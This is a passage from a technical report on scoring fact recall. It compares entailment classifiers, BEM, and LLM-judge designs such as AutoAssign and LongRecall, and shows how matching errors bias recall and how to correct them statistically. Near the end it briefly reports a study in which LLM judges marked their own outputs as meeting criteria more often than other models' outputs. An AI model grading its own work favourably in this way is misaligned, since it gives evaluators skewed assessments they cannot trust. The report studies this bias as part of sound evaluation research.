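Using the whole answer as the premise also causes problems, because these classifiers learned mostly from short texts. *SummaC* (2021), which checks summaries against their sources, got its best results by comparing single sentences, or two source sentences with one summary sentence. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) reports poor performance on contracts averaging 80 sentences when the model accepted only 512 tokens. *ALiiCE* (2024) notes that ALCE's citation checks join several passages, which can exceed the classifier's input limit and cut off the evidence. Even within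 the limit, irrelevant text may make the classifier less accurate.

Splitting the premise into sentences solves the length problem but separates evidence that belongs together. The claim that the Corrow Bridge opened in 1931 follows only from two statements combined, that it was started in 1928 and that it opened three years later. A classifier given these statements separately should label both "neutral", and taking the highest or average probability would not recover the match. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* still scores each retrieved sentence separately. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) found that choosing a suitable size for both premise and hypothesis made the verdicts more accurate.

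Even with both statements in the premise, the classifier has to add three to 1928. Other dates depend on information outside the text. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "February 2022" and "4 months ago", which mean the same only in June 2022. The embedding results of Deng and colleagues do not show how often entailment classifiers get numbers wrong, because a classifier processes the two texts together and can compare them directly.

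Using a stronger model and giving it context can make entailment judgments much more accurate. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) checked whether 80 extracted claims followed from their source. An entailment classifier disagreed with the researchers' labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another. GPT-4o, given the source sentence, its context and the question, disagreed on 5. This check tested extraction rather than coverage, but both tasks require judging entailment.

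### Answer-equivalence classifiers

Bulian and colleagues trained a classifier called BEM (BERT matching) for the narrower purpose of deciding whether one short answer can replace another. They trained it on 9,090 human comparisons of reference answers with the outputs of question-answering systems. BEM takes the candidate answer, the reference answer and the question, which can affect whether the two answers are equivalent. For example, "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question is which teachers are retiring.

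On test pairs that were not exact matches, BEM agreed with human raters 89.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% for BERTScore and 76.0% for a simple word-overlap score. Tuning the thresholds raised agreement to 82.9% for word overlap but only to 70.9% for BERTScore, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain BERTScore's result. In *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), an expert checked BEM on short answers to questions about images. BEM was stricter than the expert in 3% of cases and more lenient in 1%.

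BEM suits fact recall less well because its raters had to reject answers with misleading or excessive additional information, whereas an answer covers a fact regardless of what else it contains. Bulian and colleagues say that their method does not apply directly to long answers. They also found that BEM tends to accept unsupported details, such as a more precise date. This is less of a fault when measuring recall than when grading correctness, since factual precision can penalize the unsupported details. *CFMatch* (2024) also raises the concern that classifiers of this kind learned only from answers to questions in one dataset, SQuAD.

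### Classifiers against language-model judges

*Conversational Gold* provides the most direct test of coverage decisions. Three crowd workers judged each of 1,356 pairs, deciding by majority vote whether the response covered the reference fact. DeBERTa, a widely used entailment classifier, agreed with the majority on 80.5% of pairs, and GPT-4o agreed on 90%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows a clearer gap, with 0.247 for DeBERTa and 0.610 for GPT-4o. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, so DeBERTa was only about 6 points better than chance and GPT-4o about 16 points better.

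DeBERTa, the weaker matcher, also ranked systems less accurately. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.6 with the human ranking, compared with 0.867 for GPT-4o's. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Matching extracted facts with DeBERTa gave much lower recall than showing GPT-4o the full response. For one leading system, recall was 0.138 with DeBERTa and 0.368 with GPT-4o. The human-written reference facts averaged 32 words, while the extraction model usually produced facts of about 14 words, and a short fact often cannot entail a longer one. But the gap was just as wide when the same model extracted both the reference facts and the response facts (0.120 and 0.379), so the difference in length cannot fully explain it.

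Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, reached a more favourable conclusion about classifiers. They collected 3,000 answers from five language models, and people judged whether each matched a reference answer. They used a larger DeBERTa entailment classifier, trained on 33 datasets, and included the question in its input. One version also used a flag showing whether the reference answer appeared verbatim in the model's answer.

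| Matcher | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, threshold 0.5 | 48.8% | 0.245 |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.555 |
| Entailment classifier | 83.6% | 0.654 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.641 |
| Entailment classifier with string match | 84.5% | 0.660 |

The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By this measure, the classifier did as well as GPT-4o, though it has only a tiny fraction of the parameters. It therefore costs far less to run, and researchers can keep a fixed copy.

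The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Balamurali and Cheng's answers were wordy, but each had only one reference answer to match, often a name or "yes". They acknowledge that their method still misses partly correct and multi-step answers, which are common difficulties in fact recall. They also made GPT-4o reply with a single digit and no reasoning. I would trust a good entailment classifier with short, simple facts, but it did clearly worse in *Conversational Gold*, which is closer to the real task. Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the gap between the classifier and a current judge is probably wider.

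## Mapping facts with a language model

A general-purpose language model can judge whether an answer covers the reference facts without special training. An evaluator gives the model instructions and the texts, then records its judgments. The main design choice is what to include in each call to the model: the complete lists of facts from both the reference and the answer, the whole answer with a few reference facts, or a single reference fact with its most likely matches.

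### Both lists in one prompt

One-prompt mapping is the simplest design, and Ardestani and colleagues use it as a baseline. They give the judge the question, all the reference facts, all the generated facts and detailed instructions. The judge matches each reference fact to zero or more generated facts, and a reference fact counts as covered if it has at least one match. For the Corrow Bridge answer, a correct reply would match the designer in both lists and match the flood to the high water. It would match the 1931 opening to two generated facts, that work started in 1928 and that the bridge opened three years later. The other two reference facts would have no match.

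The judge receives every candidate, so no filter can remove a match beforehand. The pairs also show which statement earned the credit, but not why the judge chose it. Ardestani and colleagues note that this makes errors hard to diagnose.

The drawback is that the judge must do a lot of work in a single reply. With 20 reference facts and 40 generated facts, there are 800 possible pairs, many on closely related subjects. The judge sometimes pairs a reference fact with itself. If the two lists have separate labels, such as R1 to R20 and G1 to G40, a program can reject such a pair, but this doesn't show whether the answer covers the fact.

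### The whole answer, ten facts at a time

*The Great Nugget Recall* presents *AutoNuggetizer*, software that uses listwise labelling. In 2024, TREC used the software to evaluate systems that search a large document collection and then write an answer of up to 400 words. One part draws up the nuggets and marks each as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. A second part, AutoAssign, checks which nuggets an answer contains.

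AutoAssign gives GPT-4o the whole answer instead of splitting it into facts. Each call also includes the user's query and at most ten nuggets. The model labels a nugget "support" if the answer fully captures it, "partial support" if the answer partially captures it, and "not support" otherwise. It returns only the labels, in the order of the nuggets.

One query asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The answer explained that they captured people inland, took them to the coast and sold them to European traders for economic gain, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's growth. AutoAssign gave these labels to five of the nuggets:

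| Nugget | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Support |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | Not support |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial support |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Support |
| The trade led to more slavery within Africa | Okay | Partial support |

TREC's main score is strict vital recall:

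strict vital recall = (vital nuggets with full support) / (all vital nuggets)

If these five were the whole list, the answer would score 2/4. The published extract of the answer mentions neither firearms nor slavery within Africa, and since the model gives no explanations, a reader can't tell why it gave the two partial labels. The model also returns only the labels, in order, so if it skips a nugget, every later label is matched to the wrong nugget. A program should at least check that the number of labels is right.

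TREC kept the procedure for 2025 but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*.

Putting several facts in one call saves money but can make the verdicts less accurate. The evidence comes from work on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, such as a list of reference facts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria separately by default to avoid halo effects, in which an impression on one criterion influences the verdict on another. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made a small judge with three billion parameters more lenient, especially toward criteria early or in the middle of the list. With such a judge, changing the order of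 the reference facts could change the score. A larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, shifted much less, so the leniency may matter little with a strong model.

### Filtering first, checking afterwards

Staged mapping splits the task into many small questions for the model instead of one or two large ones. *LongRecall*, the version by Ardestani and colleagues, has five steps.

**Fact extraction.** If the reference is an itemized list, simple rules split the generated answer into items at numbers, bullets, colons and parentheses. If annotators have divided the reference by sentence or clause, the program divides the answer the same way. Otherwise, a language model can break both texts into small facts. A further prompt has the model replace pronouns and similar expressions with names. The program also removes near-duplicates and standardizes punctuation.

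**Word filter.** For each reference fact f, the program scores every generated fact g by fuzzy Jaccard similarity:

J(f, g) = (distinct words that f and g share) / (distinct words in f and g combined)

"Fuzzy" means that slightly different spellings of a word can count as shared. The threshold is between 0.30 and 0.40, depending on the dataset. The program breaks ties and refines the ranking using the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does, but counts characters instead of words. The threshold for this measure is between 0.60 and 0.80. Only the few highest-ranking candidates go forward.

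**First entailment check.** If there is one strong candidate, the judge receives a one-to-one prompt with that candidate and the reference fact, and replies "Match" or "No Match". If there are several, it receives a multiple-choice prompt and picks either the best candidate or the smallest group that together entails the reference fact. The program treats a match as final. If the judge rejects a pair, the program doesn't check that pair again.

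**Embedding filter.** The program uses vector similarity only for reference facts that are still unmatched. It treats each reference fact as a search query and the generated facts as documents, and keeps the top candidates whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold between 0.60 and 0.65.

The judge runs a second entailment check on the new candidates, using the same two kinds of prompt. If it finds no match, the reference fact counts as missing.

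The word filter comes first because it takes almost no compute and settles the obvious cases. Unlike the threshold in ERecall, its threshold only determines which pairs the judge checks, so setting it low mainly adds calls to the judge. Setting it high is riskier, because a true match that both filters discard never reaches the judge.

Blocking rejected pairs can also lose a match that needs two statements. Take the reference fact "The Corrow Bridge opened in 1931" and these generated facts:

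- "Work on the Corrow Bridge began in 1928" shares four of ten distinct words with it, so J = 0.40.
- "The Corrow Bridge opened three years after work on it began" shares four of thirteen, so J = 0.31.

Ignoring the subsequence score, both statements pass at a threshold of 0.30, and the judge can combine them in a multiple-choice prompt. At 0.35, only the first passes. The judge rightly rejects it, because a starting date alone doesn't entail an opening date, and the program blocks that pairing of statement and fact. The embedding filter can then pass the second statement to the judge but not the first, and the second also fails on its own. The program therefore marks a covered fact as missing, even though every verdict was right. Allowing rejected statements back as possible partners in the second round would fix this but make the prompts longer.

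### Bergman and Fellini in the staged design

In the film example, ARecall wrongly counted Ingmar Bergman as covered and Federico Fellini as missing. Staged mapping should get both right. For simplicity, Ardestani and colleagues illustrate the pipeline with anchors alone, though the program compares full facts. The trace below also uses anchors for the word filter.

"Bergman" and "Bergman Jr." share one of two distinct words, so J = 0.5 and the pair goes to the judge. The one-to-one prompt contains a reference fact about Ingmar Bergman's introspective films of the 1960s and a generated fact about his son, who is reshaping art cinema today. The right verdict is "No Match", and the program blocks the pair. The embedding filter may then return one of the other three generated facts, but none describes Ingmar Bergman's films, so a second check should also find no match. The program correctly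 marks Bergman as missing after one or two calls.

On the full facts, J for this pair is about 0.24, so the word filter would not select it. The judge would receive the pair only if the embedding filter selected it. The final verdict should be the same.

"Federico Fellini" and "Il Maestro" have no words in common, so J = 0. Comparing the full facts doesn't help much, because they share mostly common words such as "the", "in" and "film". Without a candidate, the first check doesn't run. The embedding filter then compares a fact about blending fantasy and autobiography in *8½* with one about merging imagination and personal experience in *Eight and a Half*. If their similarity exceeds the threshold, the pair goes to the judge. To accept it, the judge has to link "Il Maestro" to Fellini, match both titles to the same film, and allow "1960s" in place of 1963. One call is enough for this director,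 but the verdict depends on the judge's background knowledge and strictness.

### How many calls each design needs

Suppose a list has 20 reference facts and an answer yields 40 generated facts. One-prompt mapping needs one call, while AutoAssign needs two because it takes ten reference facts at a time, regardless of the number of generated facts.

The number of calls in staged mapping varies. If each round uses one prompt per reference fact, the total lies between 0 and 40. In a plausible middle case, the first check might settle eight facts and reject the candidates for six, while the other six have no candidate. If the embedding filter then finds candidates for ten of the twelve open facts, the total would be 8 + 6 + 10 = 24 calls.

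The table below also estimates how much text the judge processes. It assumes 15 words per fact, 600 words for the answer and 150 words of instructions in every call, and leaves out the question. The staged estimate assumes two candidates per call. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Design | Contents of a call | Calls | Words of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-prompt mapping | Both lists | 1 | 1,050 |
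| Listwise labelling | Answer and ten reference facts | 2 | 1,800 |
| Staged mapping | One reference fact and two candidates | 24 | 4,680 |
| Single-fact labelling | Answer and one reference fact | 20 | 15,300 |
| All pairs | One reference fact and one generated fact | 800 | 144,000 |

One-prompt and staged mapping usually need at least one more call to make the generated facts self-contained. Staged mapping also needs up to 60 embeddings, which take little compute. It still sends less than a third as much text as single-fact labelling, because it doesn't repeat the answer for each fact.

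An evaluator can also run each question through the judge several times and take the majority verdict, which multiplies the number of judge calls in any design. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that majority voting made verdicts more reliable, but each additional vote helped less.

### Instructions about partial coverage

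AutoAssign's prompt does not define "partially captured". *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is more specific. It labels a fact "full" if the answer states it with its necessary constraints, "partial" if the answer makes the core statement but leaves out a critical qualifier, and "none" if the answer omits or contradicts the fact.

Suppose an answer says the Corrow Bridge opened in 1935 instead of 1931. Under AutoAssign's wording, a judge could choose "partial support" because the answer captures the opening but not the year. Huang and colleagues' rule about contradictions excludes that choice. Their definitions also make it clear that an answer that mentions the lorry ban but not its reason is a partial match.

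The evaluator then has to turn labels into a score. Huang and colleagues give each reference fact j a weight wⱼ of 1, 2 or 3 for its importance and calculate

weighted recall = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where sⱼ is 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. TREC's strict score gives partial coverage nothing. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, a query about the social impact of sport has three vital nuggets. The answer fully supports the one on unequal athlete pay and partly supports the ones on national pride and business interests. Its strict vital recall is 1/3. With half credit and equal weights, it would be 2/3.

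The strict rule therefore makes the score sensitive to how readily a judge chooses the middle label, partial support. On one set of nuggets in *The Great Nugget Recall*, GPT-4o gave this label in 18.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for human assessors.

LongRecall's one-to-one prompt has no middle label, so the judge must either accept or reject an incomplete statement. In one example from Ardestani and colleagues, the reference fact is about Finneas O'Connell's work as producer of Billie Eilish's "Bad Guy". The answer discussed his role across her music videos but didn't credit him as producer of that song. Human annotators accepted the match, but the language models rejected it. Under this report's definition, the models were right, because the answer doesn't entail that he produced the song.

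*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rates, on a scale from 0 to 5, how well a report addresses each nugget. Calculating the share of covered facts from these ratings still requires choosing the lowest rating that counts as covered.

Different judges also give different scores even when the definitions are clear. Huang and colleagues tested whether a search system gives better answers if a model first asks the user to clarify a vague query. Without clarification, the answers scored 19.43 out of 100 with ERNIE-4.5-Turbo as the judge, 27.74 with a GPT model and 32.19 with a Claude model. One clarifying question from GPT-5.2 raised all three scores, but by 7.0 points with ERNIE and only 2.1 with the GPT model and 2.4 with the Claude model.

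### Showing the judge the question

The question can supply what a short reference fact leaves out. For example, the reference fact "1931" means nothing without the question of when the Corrow Bridge opened. Both AutoAssign and the one-prompt baseline from Ardestani and colleagues include the question. The question adds less when a reference fact is carefully written, because such a fact should make sense alone.

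Showing the question can also lead a judge to grade the answer's helpfulness instead of looking for the fact. In one example from Ardestani and colleagues, the reference fact concerned investment inflows and job creation, while the answer discussed lost market access and economic uncertainty. Both are reasonable points about economic effects, and the human annotators accepted the match. The models rejected it, and a test of coverage should too, since an answer can discuss uncertainty without implying anything about jobs.

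Results also depend on how the prompt defines a match between the answer and the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to accept a response only if its final answer is "semantically equivalent to the REFERENCE with respect to the QUESTION". This criterion suits questions with one short answer but is too strict for fact recall, because an answer that gives both the lorry ban and the reason for it covers the ban without being equivalent to it. The prompt also instructs the judge to disregard everything before the final answer, and in a long explanation most of the facts may come before it.

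A suitable prompt would use the question only to interpret the reference fact, and then ask whether the answer states or entails that fact.

### Whole answers or extracted facts

A judge that receives the whole answer can combine statements from different paragraphs and detect when a later sentence withdraws an earlier one. Suppose an answer includes the claim that Marta Lindqvist designed the Corrow Bridge and, two sentences later, a statement that historians have since disproved this. An extraction program might list the first claim as a separate fact, and a judge given only that claim would count it. Judging the whole answer also avoids losing information during extraction, such as the missing condition in the gold-price example from *VeriFact*.

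People usually worry that a judge will overlook a fact in a long text. Peng and colleagues tested this with 1,615 criteria for research reports that averaged 7,100 tokens. Each judge saw a whole report and one criterion at a time. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied criteria, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on research reports |
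|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% |

The criteria also covered format and logic, but Gemini still reached 93.8% on the factual criteria alone. A strong judge can therefore assess a long answer, while a weak one may do no better than chance. The test was easier than some fact lists in one respect, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combined several independent conditions. Such criteria often cause disputes over partial coverage.

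Extracting facts from the answer lets the judge name the statement behind each verdict, so a person can check a match without rereading the answer. It also removes distracting text. Ardestani and colleagues describe another dispute, in which the reference fact concerned the Apui Mosaic, a conservation area, but the answer described the municipality of Apui. Some of the models accepted the match, and Ardestani and colleagues suspect that the answer's long justification drew attention away from the difference. A combined method could give the judge the whole answer and ask it to quote the passage that covers the fact. This would keep the context and still give a person a passage to check.

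### Letting the judge use its own knowledge

A judge measuring fact recall should compare the answer with the reference list, even if the list is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether language models do this. They took questions from four datasets, replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones, and wrote one-sentence answers that agreed with either the original or the replacement. In one case, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but the judge rejected the answer because the enemy is Shere Khan.

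GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of these matching wrong answers on Natural Questions when the replacements were drawn at random from answers of the same type, while GPT-4.1 accepted 50.3% and GPT-5 accepted 98.7%. GPT-4o accepted 71.2% when the replacements were wrong but plausible. Plausible errors are probably more typical of real fact lists, so the random replacements exaggerate the practical risk.

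The reverse error is smaller but more persistent. When the reference was a random wrong answer and the response gave the true one, the judge should have rejected the response because the two didn't match. GPT-4o failed to reject it in 8.3% of cases, and GPT-5 in 7.4%. In a measure of fact recall, this error would credit an answer for stating a truth that contradicts the list. It is better to correct the list than to use a judge that rewards the truth, because with such a judge the score would no longer measure coverage of the list.

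Instructions help only partly. The random replacements lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy on Natural Questions by 37.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues reduced the loss to 22.5 points by telling the model to rely solely on the reference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points, because the reasoning often used information from the model's training. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 13.0 to 8.1 points.

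The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* bans outside knowledge altogether. A judge that followed the ban literally would have to reject "Il Maestro" as a name for Fellini, because the answer never explains it. Knowledge of aliases, units and synonyms helps a judge understand what an answer states, but a judge might also use outside knowledge to supply a claim the answer doesn't make. For example, a judge familiar with Christopher Nolan's films might accept "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker" as covering the fact that he directed *Inception*. Something similar may have happened in the dispute over illegal workers and compensation for dismissal, where Ardestani and colleagues attribute the models' acceptance to the models' knowledge of law.

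A more precise instruction would let the model use outside knowledge to interpret names, dates and terms, but not to add claims. The boundary isn't always clear. For example, the fact that the Labour Relations Act governs compensation for dismissal could count as part of a legal term's meaning or as a missing step in the argument. A prompt that needs to settle such cases should include examples of both.

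## How matching errors change the recall score

Two error rates determine how far a matcher shifts fact recall. Let ν be the share of covered facts that the matcher misses, and φ the share of missing facts that it wrongly credits. If the true recall is r, the matcher credits a share 1 − ν of the covered facts and a share φ of the missing ones, so on average

measured recall = r(1 − ν) + (1 − r)φ

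The same formula applies to medical screening tests, where 1 − ν is the test's sensitivity and 1 − φ its specificity.

Subtracting r from both sides gives the bias, (1 − r)φ − rν. The false positives and false negatives cancel when these two terms are equal, which happens at

r = φ/(φ + ν)

The matcher overstates recall below this point and understates it above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with φ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, whose errors cancel at a true score of 0.75. That judge would score an answer with a true recall of 0.30 at 0.48 and a complete answer at 0.90. Whether a judge is generous or strict therefore depends on how complete the answers are.

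Matcher precision and matcher recall show the same bias in another way. Suppose the matcher correctly credits T facts. The number it counts as covered is T divided by its precision, and the number truly covered is T divided by its recall, so

facts counted / facts truly covered = matcher recall / matcher precision

A matcher with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.9 overstates fact recall by 29%. If the two figures are swapped, it understates fact recall by 22%. F1, a common average of precision and recall, is the same in both cases and so hides the direction of the error. When precision equals recall, the total is right even if many verdicts are wrong. (If both are zero, as for ARecall on the film directors, the ratio is undefined.)

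Precision also depends on the answers. The judge with φ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1 has a precision of 0.90 when the true recall is 0.75, but only 0.56 when it is 0.30, because more facts are then missing and can be credited by mistake. An evaluator therefore can't apply a precision figure from one set of answers to much better or worse ones. The rates ν and φ carry over more easily, though not always.

### Reversed rankings

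Suppose answer A covers more facts than answer B but paraphrases them, while B uses the reference's wording. A matcher that handles paraphrase poorly will miss more of A's facts than of B's.

| Answer | True recall | ν | φ | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, paraphrased | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44 |
| B, reference wording | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.50 |

B scores 0.06 higher than A, although A is better by 0.10. Adding more questions would not correct this because the error is systematic, and it would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

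The results in *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) show a reversal of this kind. The researchers tested systems that search a document collection and then give a short answer, using 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires two Wikipedia articles. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers and compared its verdicts with exact matching against the reference answer.

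| Answering model | Correct by exact match | ν | φ | Correct according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.329 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.315 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.304 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The judge's scores rank the three models in the reverse of their order by exact match. (The paper's calibration table lists 0.21 as the true rate for all three. This appears to be a mistake, because the error formula reproduces the judge's scores only with the values above, which come from the main results for one of the search methods.) The example is limited as evidence about fact recall because the judge saw the retrieved documents but not the reference answer, and exact match counted differences in capitalization as mismatches. Some of the judge's "false positives" may therefore be correct answers in a different form.

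### How a permissive judge narrows gaps

If ν and φ are the same for two answers, the ranking survives but the gap between them shrinks:

measured gap = (1 − ν − φ) × true gap

A permissive judge might credit every covered fact but also 30% of the missing ones (ν = 0, φ = 0.30). Answers with true recalls of 0.90 and 0.50 would then score 0.93 and 0.65. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28 because the weaker answer has more missing facts for the judge to credit. If the facts are independent, an evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many of them to establish the smaller gap with the same confidence.

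The factor 1 − ν − φ is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect matcher and 0 for one that credits missing facts as often as covered ones.

### Why longer answers can score higher

A longer answer gives the matcher more chances to make a false match. Suppose the matcher compares a missing reference fact with each of n generated facts, and each comparison has a probability q of producing a false match, independently of the others. The matcher then credits the missing fact unless all n comparisons come out right:

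φ = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.005, φ is about 0.10 for 20 generated facts and 0.39 for 100. If an answer covers half the reference list and the matcher misses nothing, adding 80 irrelevant facts to the original 20 raises its score from 0.55 to 0.70. The US standards institute NIST uses the same formula for recognition systems that compare one person with a gallery of N people. Its approximation, N times the false match rate, works only when the product is small. For 100 facts here, it would give 0.50 instead of 0.39.

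The independence assumption probably exaggerates the effect. False matches tend to concentrate on reference facts that closely resemble facts in the answer, such as a date similar to other dates there. Suppose that 10% of the missing facts have q = 0.05 and the rest have q = 0. The average is still 0.005, but φ now rises only from 0.06 to 0.10 as the answer grows from 20 facts to 100. The generated facts also resemble each other, so a matcher that rejects one will often reject similar ones. Padding an answer with facts on an unrelated subject should produce fewer false matches than the formula predicts, but padding it with facts that closely resemble the missing ones could produce more.

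Staged mapping limits the number of chances for a false match by sending the judge only a few candidates for each reference fact, although a longer answer may supply more candidates that are easy to mistake for a match. A judge that reads the whole answer does not make n separate comparisons, so the formula describes it only roughly.

Length can also hide false negatives. If the matcher misses the statement that covers a fact, it may still credit the fact because it falsely matches another statement. This lowers ν and brings the score closer to the true recall, even though the match is wrong.

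Longer answers can score higher without inflation, because complete answers need more words. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But two answering models in the study had almost equal average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, although one wrote 2.3 times as much as the other. This suggests that the judges rewarded the criteria covered rather than length. However, the comparison could hardly have detected the inflation described here. Even the longer answers had only about 520 characters, or perhaps eight facts, for which the formula with q = 0.005 gives φ = 0.04.

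*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI systems, tested much longer texts. Across 800 reports, length had almost no correlation with the judge's average score, and the same was true within most of the 50 tasks. But the judge rated each report's quality on five dimensions and did not count matches against a list, so these results don't show how fast φ grows with the number of generated facts.

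### Correcting the score

If an evaluator knows ν and φ, solving the error formula for r recovers the true recall:

r = (measured recall − φ) / (1 − ν − φ)

For answer A this gives (0.44 − 0.05)/0.65 = 0.60, and for answer B (0.50 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.50, which restores the right order. The correction comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a "bad estimate" of how common a disease is.

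In practice, an evaluator estimates ν and φ from a calibration set, a sample of facts that people have also labelled. Sampling error then enters from three places. Write m for measured recall, n for the number of facts the matcher judged, and k₁ and k₀ for the numbers of truly covered and truly missing facts in the calibration set. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance, which in this notation is

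variance of r = [m(1 − m)/n + r²ν(1 − ν)/k₁ + (1 − r)²φ(1 − φ)/k₀] / (1 − ν − φ)²

Suppose a system writes many answers like A, and the matcher judges 2,000 facts. With known error rates, the standard error of the corrected recall is 0.017. If the rates are estimated from 100 covered and 100 missing facts, it rises to 0.048, so a 95% interval extends about 0.09 on either side. Most of the added uncertainty comes from ν, and labelling more covered facts would reduce it fastest. For a single answer with 20 reference facts, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.17, so the correction is useful only for averages over many questions.

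A corrected estimate can be very uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The correction reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that validated the test included only 32 uninfected people.

These formulas also treat facts as independent, although facts from the same answer are likely to share errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers to calculate its intervals. It applies the correction to a judge that decides whether pairs of comments from different reviewers are similar, a task close to fact matching. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 5% of a large set of pairs similar, the corrected share would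 be only about 2%, because when most pairs don't match, even a 3% false-positive rate can produce more than half of the reported matches.

The correction can produce impossible values. If φ = 0.30 and ν = 0, a measured recall of 0.25 becomes −0.07. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such values to zero. A negative result may be sampling noise, but it can also mean that the calibration rates don't apply to the answers being scored. As J approaches zero, so does the denominator, and small errors in the inputs cause very large errors in the result.

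### When error rates differ between systems

The correction fails if an evaluator uses the same ν and φ for systems that write differently. Averaging the rates of answers A and B gives ν = 0.175 and φ = 0.05, and the corrected recalls are then 0.50 for A and 0.58 for B. This increases B's false lead from 0.06 to 0.08. With shared rates, the correction divides the measured gap by J, so as long as J is positive, it can make the gap larger but can't change its sign.

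Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged them. Gemma was truly ahead by 0.048, but it was 0.127 behind in the raw verdicts and 0.330 behind after the correction with shared rates (95% interval 0.194 to 0.493). The judge's J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and only 0.094 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of 0.127 by 0.382 gives 0.332, almost exactly the corrected gap.

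Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −0.635 to +0.528, was too wide to be useful. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still changed a true gap of 0.003 to −0.089. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, but does not treat a small difference as a guarantee that the shared correction is accurate.

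A judge's error rates may also differ between systems if it is related to one of them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program could check. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when they had written the output themselves. If φ were 0.10 for other models' answers and 0.15 for the judge's own, the judge's own answer would score 2.5 points higher than another model's when both had a true recall of 0.5. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points relative to a majority vote of five judges. Majority voting reduced the bias in the experiments with checkable criteria but did not remove it.

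### What calibration can gain

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recently tested the Rogan–Gladen correction with language-model judges, using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes as the calibration set, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

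An evaluator could also ignore the judge and estimate recall from the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated that, if ν and φ are equal and the judge has labelled an unlimited number of items, the corrected score can have a smaller variance than this estimate only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. None of their seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

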